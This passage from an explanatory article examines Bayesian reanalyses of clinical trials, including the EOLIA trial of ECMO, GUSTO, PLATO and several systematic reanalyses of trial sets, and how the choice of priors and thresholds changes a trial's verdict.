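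The probability is lower still, ranging from 0% to 4%, if we describe the planned effect as 20 fewer deaths per 100 patients. This is because the planners assumed that 60% of the control group would die, in which case a relative risk of 0.67 would prevent 20 deaths per 100. Only 46% died, so the same relative risk would prevent about 15. Preventing 20 would require a relative risk of about 0.57.

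Goligher and colleagues suggest a much lower standard, 2 deaths prevented per 100 patients. They estimate that about 25,000 Americans a year have ARDS this severe, so a benefit of that size would save about 500 lives a year. The probability of meeting this standard is 92% under the non-informative prior and ranges from 78% to 98% across all the priors. For a standard of 10 deaths prevented per 100, which is close to what the trial observed, the probability ranges from 13% for the strong sceptic to 79% for someone who fully accepts the earlier studies. Doctors with different priors could therefore agree that ECMO probably helps but disagree about whether it helps enough to send a patient to a distant specialist centre.

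The evidence of benefit was stronger in GUSTO than in EOLIA. With a flat prior, the probability of any benefit was 99.95% in GUSTO and 96% in EOLIA. The probability of the effect that each trial's designers had in mind was about 50% in GUSTO (a difference of 1 percentage point) and 18% in EOLIA (a relative risk of 0.67). Yet Brophy and Joseph, who reanalysed GUSTO, urged doctors to hold back, while Goligher and colleagues, who reanalysed EOLIA, supported the view that ECMO probably works. Brophy and Joseph emphasised the probability of a clinically important benefit instead of any benefit, whereas Goligher and colleagues emphasised the probability of any benefit instead of a very large one.

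### Which prior is reasonable for ECMO?

Goligher and colleagues place their strong sceptic at the upper limit of reasonable doubt, because modern ECMO research has no trial as large as the imaginary one of 264 patients. This argument is not very convincing, since doubt about a new treatment can also come from the record of medical trials in general. According to a discussion of the reanalysis on the clinical blog EMCrit, underpowered trials often overestimate a treatment's effect.

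The prior that van Zwet and his colleagues built from Cochrane trials was not designed with ECMO in mind, so it offers a separate check. Applied to EOLIA's result, it gives a relative risk of about 0.85 and an 89% probability of benefit. That is closer to the 88% from the strongly sceptical prior than to the 96% from EOLIA alone. Strong scepticism therefore seems a sensible starting point for someone with no special knowledge of ECMO, and it still leaves a benefit likely.

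The three earlier studies are weaker evidence. Two were not randomised, and Goligher and colleagues worried about poor care in the control groups and about the effect of moving patients to specialist centres. Giving these studies less weight barely changes the probability of any benefit, which stays above 90% even when their weight is cut by nine-tenths. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because the EOLIA data alone give a probability of 96%.

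Goligher and colleagues planned their analysis after EOLIA's results were public and did not register it. The group included Alain Combes, who had led the trial, and several members reported payments from companies that make equipment for this kind of treatment. The group acknowledges that it could no longer survey doctors' prior beliefs, because the trial's result would have influenced the answers. In their defence, they kept the trial's original outcome and published results for a wide range of priors, so a reader who suspects they favoured the treatment can use the results for the sceptical priors.

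### What changed the reading of EOLIA

The reanalysis was more favourable than the original report mostly because it calculated a different quantity. The frequentist analysis tested whether the data were strong enough to reject "no effect" at the 5% level, and they were not. The Bayesian analysis calculated the probability of a benefit. With almost no prior information, this was 96%, or one minus half the p-value of 0.09, allowing for rounding. Both figures rest on the same evidence, but only Bayes' theorem justifies calling the 96% the probability that ECMO saves lives. The sceptical priors lowered this probability, so they cannot explain the more favourable result.

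A frequentist could also have written a more favourable summary. The confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction in the risk of death to a 4% increase, and the claim that ECMO has some benefit has a severity of about 0.95. As Neyman warned, failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it, so a p-value of 0.09 does not justify the editorial's conclusion that routine ECMO was no better than rescue ECMO.

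The trial also did not compare ECMO with no ECMO, because more than a quarter of the control patients received ECMO as a rescue. This probably made the groups' results more alike. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that when the investigators tried to estimate the result without these crossovers, they got a hazard ratio of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.02, p = 0.055). That estimate depends on assumptions about how ECMO affects the patients who cross over, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. It is also less relevant to a hospital that can offer rescue ECMO.

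Extra data made a difference, as they had in GUSTO. EOLIA's credible interval excluded a relative risk of 1 once the model included the earlier studies. In 2020 Combes and other researchers combined the patient records of EOLIA with those of CESAR, the one randomised trial among the three earlier studies. After 90 days, 36% of the 214 patients assigned to ECMO had died, compared with 48% of the other 215. The relative risk was 0.75, with a p-value of 0.013. This frequentist analysis crossed the conventional threshold because it had 180 more patients than EOLIA alone.

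Guidelines also moved towards recommending ECMO. In 2017, before EOLIA reported, a joint American and European panel said that it needed more evidence to recommend for or against ECMO in severe ARDS. In 2023 the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine recommended it for patients who met EOLIA's entry criteria, provided that an experienced centre treated them. In 2024 the American Thoracic Society made a weaker suggestion to use it in selected patients. The later two panels could draw on the combined results of the two randomised trials, so their advice is not good evidence that the Bayesian reanalysis changed practice.

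## How often reanalysis changes a trial's verdict

GUSTO and EOLIA attracted Bayesian reanalyses because doctors were already arguing about them, so they are a poor guide to how often a reanalysis changes a trial's conclusion. To find out, several teams have reanalysed every trial that met fixed criteria.

Yarnell, Abrams and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trials in critical care*, covered 82 multicentre trials from five journals between 2008 and 2018 in which death was the main outcome. For each trial, they surveyed clinicians to set a minimal clinically important difference, the smallest effect that would justify changing treatment. They called a trial positive if the probability of a benefit larger than this was above 50%. These details come from *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials* (Taylor, Puxty and colleagues, 2025).

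Wijeysundera, Austin and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian statistical inference enhances the interpretation of contemporary randomized controlled trials*, analysed 88 trials from the 2004 issues of four general medical journals, each under three priors. Hemming, Melo and colleagues (2023), in *A re‐analysis of 150 women's health trials*, used a vague, practically flat prior. They called the evidence strong if it gave at least a 95% probability to one of three conclusions: a benefit of 0.5 percentage points or more, a harm that large, or a "trivial" effect smaller than either. Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results*, took 130 trials from 2021 that had not reached statistical significance, with 169 main outcomes between them.

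In the table, a negative result is one without a statistically significant benefit.

| Trials | Prior | Bayesian standard | Negative results that changed | Significant results that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 in critical care | Sceptical | Over 50% probability of an important benefit | 7 of 78 | 2 of 4 |
| 82 in critical care | Enthusiastic | Same | 20 of 78 | – |
| 88 in general medicine | Flat | Over 95% probability of any benefit | 5 of 49 | 0 of 39 |
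| 88 in general medicine | Sceptical | Same | 0 of 49 | 5 of 39 |
| 88 in general medicine | Enthusiastic | Same | 15 of 49 | – |
| 150 in women's health | Vague | At least 95% probability of benefit, harm or a trivial effect | 8 of 102 | 1 of 48 |
| 130 that missed significance | Flat | Over 95% probability of any benefit | 12 of 169 | – |

Most negative results stayed negative under every prior. In critical care, the Bayesian analysis with a sceptical prior agreed with the original verdict in 73 of 82 trials, or 89%. High agreement was easy to reach because only four of the trials had been significant. Calling every trial negative would have matched the original verdict 95% of the time. Of the nine trials that the Bayesian analysis called positive, only two had been significant.

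The enthusiastic priors changed many more verdicts, but they started close to the threshold for concluding that a treatment works. Wijeysundera's version starts at a 95% probability of benefit, so the more interesting result is that in 34 negative trials, the data lowered that probability below 95%.

### A lower threshold for benefit

Under a flat prior, a probability of benefit above 95% is the same standard as a two-sided p-value below 0.10 in the treatment's favour. Any result that favours the treatment with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 would therefore count as a changed verdict, including the invented trial, with p = 0.067. A frequentist who raised the significance threshold to 0.10 would have changed the same 5 verdicts in general medicine and the same 12 among the 2021 outcomes.

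Hemming and colleagues tried a stricter cut-off of 97.5%. Of their eight changed verdicts, three had been for benefit, three for harm and two for a trivial effect. Only the two for a trivial effect met the stricter cut-off. The other six could not have met it, because when p is above 0.05, a flat prior leaves less than 97.5% of the probability on either side of zero.

The critical care standard, by contrast, requires an important benefit to be more likely than not. Under a flat prior, a trial of any size meets it if the estimate exceeds the important difference. A sceptical prior makes the standard harder to meet, but the invented trial would still meet it if the important difference were 2 deaths per 100 patients, since the sceptic's probability of a benefit that large is 71%. Taylor and colleagues consider a probability above 50% necessary, but possibly not sufficient, for recommending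 a treatment. They report that the verdicts differed because the trials were designed to detect larger effects than the minimum clinicians thought worthwhile, so a trial could miss its target and still make a worthwhile benefit likely.

A lower threshold may be reasonable, and the sets of trials offer a rough check. If none of the treatments had any effect, about 2.6% of negative results would have a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 in the treatment's favour. The actual share was 5 of 49 in general medicine, 12 of 169 among the 2021 outcomes and 8 of 102 in women's health, where Hemming and colleagues also counted the trials with at least a 95% probability of any benefit. The total is 25 of 320, or 8%, about three times the share expected by chance. Probably no more than about a third of these 25 results came from treatments that do nothing.

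A real effect may still be too small to matter. Andrew Gelman, in his blog post *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026), calls it a mistake to treat the probability of a positive average effect as "the real question of interest". Wijeysundera and colleagues calculated the probability that each treatment's effect was larger than its trial's designers had assumed. This probability was above 50% in only 21 of the 39 positive trials under a flat prior, and in 9 under a sceptical prior.

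Efthimiou and colleagues did a similar reanalysis of 234 significant outcomes in cancer trials. In 25 of them, the treatment had less than a 50% probability of cutting the hazard by at least 20%, a standard that American oncologists proposed in 2014 for some advanced cancers. With a flat prior, the probability is below 50% exactly when the published hazard ratio is above 0.80, so a reader could find the same 25 outcomes by looking at the published estimates.

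The choice of prior can change an uncertain result more than the choice of threshold. One of the 2021 trials compared blinatumomab, a leukaemia drug, with chemotherapy in children and young adults who had relapsed. The hazard ratio was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 1.03. Efthimiou and colleagues give a 96% probability that the drug is better and a 74% probability that it cuts the hazard by at least 20%, and they warn that dismissing such evidence could deprive patients of a useful treatment. The strongest sceptical prior from the EOLIA reanalysis would lower those probabilities to about 86% and 21%.

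Efthimiou and colleagues checked their results with a prior they describe as heavily sceptical. Among the 113 outcomes that the trials reported as ratios, the number with over a 95% probability of benefit fell only from 10 to 8. But that prior allows ratios from 0.41 to 2.42, which gives it about a ninth of the weight of the strong sceptic's prior for EOLIA, so the check hardly tests whether the results would convince someone with serious doubts.

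### No effect, or too little evidence?

Hemming and colleagues were mainly worried about the opposite mistake, reading a non-significant result as proof that a treatment does nothing. In a trial of two ways of giving misoprostol to induce labour, 47 of 73 women in one group had a vaginal birth, compared with 48 of 73 in the other. The researchers reported this as evidence that the two methods were similar, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 17 percentage points fewer vaginal births to 14 points more.

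INFANT, a trial of computerised monitoring of babies' heart rates during labour, enrolled more than 46,000 women. Its result was also non-significant, but its interval ran only from −0.16 to +0.15 points. The Bayesian analysis put the probability that the effect was trivial at practically 100%. Of the 102 non-significant trials, only one other gave strong evidence of a trivial effect, and 94 were inconclusive.

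The confidence intervals already show the difference between these two trials, and Hemming and colleagues found that the credible intervals nearly matched them. The Bayesian analysis added a requirement to say how large an effect matters. A frequentist could specify this too, but trial reports seldom include it.

In *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) concluded almost the opposite about negative trials, that most trials in the field were large enough to provide definitive evidence for the null hypothesis. They calculated Bayes factors for 35 fertility trials published in four leading medical journals between 2010 and 2025, and treated a result as inconclusive unless its Bayes factor was at least 3 in either direction. By that standard, 30 results agreed with the original significance tests, with 8 supporting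 an effect and 22 supporting no effect. The other five, four non-significant and one significant, were inconclusive.

The two reanalyses reach different results largely because they address different questions. Suppose a fertility trial enrols 1,000 women and 30% of each group have a baby. The standard error of the difference in birth rates is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −5.7 to +5.7 points.

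| Question | Answer | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is an effect smaller than 0.5 points, under a flat prior? | 14% | Inconclusive |
| How much better does exactly zero predict the data than the fertility team's alternative? | 7 times | Supports no effect |

The alternative in the second row is a normal distribution on the log odds ratio with a standard deviation of 1. It gives 95% probability to odds ratios between 0.14 and 7.1, and this trial rules out most of that range. The analysis favors zero effect because the alternative put so much probability on enormous effects, as in Lindley's paradox. "Definitive" is too strong because the treatment might still add 4 or 5 births per 100, which would matter to a couple deciding whether to pay for it.

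Gao and colleagues report that their verdicts stayed the same when they changed the prior's standard deviation from 0.5 to 2. This is hard to believe, because in the 1,000-woman trial that change should raise the Bayes factor for the null from about 4 to about 15. Most of the Bayes factors they report for non-significant trials moved by less than 1%. The calculation may have varied the prior on the baseline success rate rather than the prior on the treatment effect. An estimate based on the published figures is that roughly half of the 22 trials that supported no effect would become inconclusive with the narrower prior.

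The one significant result that they call inconclusive is also doubtful. Its p-value is 0.0007 and its Bayes factor is 1.1. Under their prior, a trial would need more than a million patients to produce both, so the two numbers probably come from different comparisons.

Both teams included a trial of a six-month lifestyle programme for obese women before fertility treatment. Hemming and colleagues cite it as strong evidence of harm, because women in the programme had fewer vaginal births within two years. Gao and colleagues list it as non-significant, with an inconclusive Bayes factor of 1.4. The teams may have used slightly different data, but the two standards would often lead to different verdicts on a result this close to p = 0.05. Under the 95% rule, such a result counts as evidence of some effect, while a Bayes factor at p = 0.05 can rarely exceed 2.5. A reanalysis can therefore make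 the evidence from the same borderline result look stronger or weaker, depending on which Bayesian standard the team picks.

### Did later trials agree?

A changed verdict is an improvement only if it is more accurate, and the best way to check is to run another trial. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK compared treatment for septic shock guided by blood flow to the skin with treatment guided by lactate in the blood. The p-value for deaths within 28 days was 0.06. ICCN's *Same p-Value, Different Certainty* (2026), a newsletter article for intensive care staff, describes a 2020 reanalysis that found a probability of benefit between about 90% and 97%, depending on the prior. ICCN says the interpretation of the trial changed "purely through a change in statistical lens".

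The 97% at the top of the range is what a flat prior gives for p = 0.06, so it adds no information to the p-value. The Cochrane prior gave 91% for the invented trial, which had nearly the same p-value, so about 90% seems a fair starting point for ANDROMEDA-SHOCK too. That probability is still a good reason not to say the trial showed no benefit.

Even someone who accepted the 97% should expect an identical repeat of the trial to reach significance only about 48% of the time. The repeat would find an effect in the same direction about 91% of the time. So one later negative trial would not refute the reanalysis, though a large one that found no difference in deaths would count heavily against it. ICCN does not make the obvious check of comparing its figures with mortality in the follow-up trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2.

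*Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* reviews 19 single-centre critical care trials that found a significant fall in deaths. Later multicentre trials rarely confirmed the benefit, and one found that intensive control of blood glucose significantly increased deaths. Guidelines based on the early results typically took a decade to change. The comparison with the trials that Yarnell and his colleagues reanalysed is rough, because those were multicentre trials, which tend to be more reliable. But if significant results fail this often, a result that narrowly misses significance needs more support than a high probability of benefit under a flat prior. For EOLIA, that support came from combining it with an earlier trial.

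Reanalysis weakened the positive result of PLATO, the ticagrelor trial that Brophy and Gelman criticised. The trial compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel, another drug that prevents clots, in 18,624 patients with heart attacks or unstable angina. *Antiplatelet and Antithrombin Strategies in Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports that 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack or stroke or died from vascular causes during the trial, compared with 11.7% on clopidogrel. The overall hazard ratio was 0.84 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.92), but in the United States it was 1.27 (0.92 to 1.75).

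Brophy and Gelman's hierarchical estimate of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of benefit of about 84%, down from near certainty. The probability fell because the model treated the regions as a sample from a wider population in which the drug's effect varies, and a prior against ticagrelor had little to do with it. A frequentist random-effects model would treat the regions the same way.

The dispute is about whether the American result reflects a real difference. The published figures imply a hazard ratio of about 0.81 outside the United States. If we had picked one country in advance, a gap that large would appear by chance about 1% of the time. But PLATO took place in 43 countries, so a gap that large in one of them is much less surprising. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* gives a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between the 1,814 North American patients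 and the rest.

The regional results may also have a medical explanation. According to *Variation in Patient Profiles and Outcomes in US and Non-US Subgroups*, three independent teams concluded that differences in aspirin dose may partly account for them. The FDA warns doctors against combining ticagrelor with more than 100 mg of aspirin a day. If aspirin is the explanation, the hierarchical average is too pessimistic for a patient on a low dose, because it treats a known difference as unexplained variation.

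Brophy and Gelman cite three later randomised trials of ticagrelor, which they say showed no benefit, as support for the cautious reading. One of them is TC4, a Canadian trial whose report Brophy co-wrote. *Focused Update* describes it as a relatively small, single-centre trial and notes that its main analysis used the North American patients from PLATO as a prior. TC4 is therefore not fully independent confirmation of what those patients seemed to show. Of the other two trials, one enrolled East Asian patients and the other enrolled patients aged 70 or over. Brophy and Gelman wrote in 2025 that nobody had run a second American trial, which would be the most direct test.

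### Is reanalysis changing practice?

ICCN claims that Bayesian reanalysis is "quietly rewriting" critical care practice. Its evidence is mostly a list of trials that researchers have reinterpreted. It says many ECMO programmes reconsidered their position after the EOLIA reanalysis, but it gives no figures on how many did so or what they did next.

PROPPR, a trial of blood transfusion after severe injury, shows that practice can change without a Bayesian analysis. It compared a balanced mix of plasma, platelets and red cells with a mix containing more red cells, and found no significant difference in overall deaths. Fewer patients on the balanced mix bled to death in the first 24 hours, and hospitals widely adopted that mix. *Use of Bayesian Statistics to Reanalyze Data* later found a high probability that the balanced mix reduces deaths, but noted that doctors were already using it.

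Advocates also tend to choose trials that make the method look powerful. ICCN's leading examples of misread negative trials are EOLIA and ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, both of which narrowly missed significance. If researchers reanalyse only trials whose estimates favoured the treatment with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, a flat prior will always give a probability of benefit between 95% and 97.5%. The median probability was 67% in Wijeysundera's 49 negative trials, which were not chosen for being close to significance.

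ICCN also compares two trials with p-values near 0.04. For DanGer Shock, which tested a small heart pump in patients with shock after a heart attack, reanalyses gave a probability of 76% to 98% that the pump reduces deaths. For EMPULSE, the range was 90% to 99%. ICCN concludes that trials with the same p-value can differ in certainty. With a flat prior, however, two trials with p = 0.04 both have a 98% probability of benefit. The lower ends of the two ranges differ because of the priors and how much weight each trial's data carry against them. The DanGer Shock reanalyses are useful for showing that the size of the benefit is uncertain, since the probability that the pump cuts the risk of death by more than 15% ranged from 15% to 72%.

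ICCN concedes that most reanalyses in critical care are unplanned, so researchers choose the priors after they know the result. Taylor and colleagues describe the resulting suspicion that a disappointed team is taking a "second shot" at a positive trial. One remedy is to use a standard set of sceptical, neutral and optimistic priors in every reanalysis. This limits a team's freedom to pick a convenient prior, but the team can still choose which trial to reanalyse and what probability to call convincing.

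Planned Bayesian analyses have problems too. In *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials*, Turner, Tweed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 69 trials from 2019 to 2024 whose main analysis was Bayesian. In 10 of the trials, they could not tell whether any prior was informative. Of the 15 trials that definitely used an informative prior, only 4 reported results under a different one. They advise researchers to justify a Bayesian analysis carefully, state whether the methods and priors were planned in advance, and consider frequentist alternatives. Their findings are limited to main analyses, but a team reanalysing a trial whose result it already knows has even more reason to follow this advice.

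A changed verdict is easier to trust when the analysis was planned before the results were known. ODYSSEY tested an HIV drug in children, only 85 of whom weighed less than 14 kg. When these lighter children were analysed alone, their treatment failure rate was 18 percentage points lower on the drug, with an interval from 36 points lower to 2 points higher. Before seeing any results, the investigators had asked clinicians how much the effect might differ between lighter and heavier children, and they used the answers to borrow data from the heavier group. The estimated benefit shrank to 10 points, but the interval narrowed to between 2 and 19, and the verdict changed from "not unacceptably worse" to "better".

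In PRINCIPLE, which tested treatments for COVID-19 outside hospital, the inhaled steroid budesonide had a 96% probability of reducing hospital admissions and deaths. The investigators did not declare success because they had set the threshold at 97.5% before the trial. In a reanalysis that required only a 95% probability of any benefit, the same result would have been a success.

EURO EWING 2012 set a lower threshold, also in advance. It compared two widely used chemotherapy regimens for a rare bone cancer, so a wrong choice between them would do less harm than approving a useless new drug. The trial's leading clinicians said they would accept one regimen as standard if it had an 80% chance of being better. The American regimen had a probability above 99% of being better, and would also have met the usual frequentist standard.
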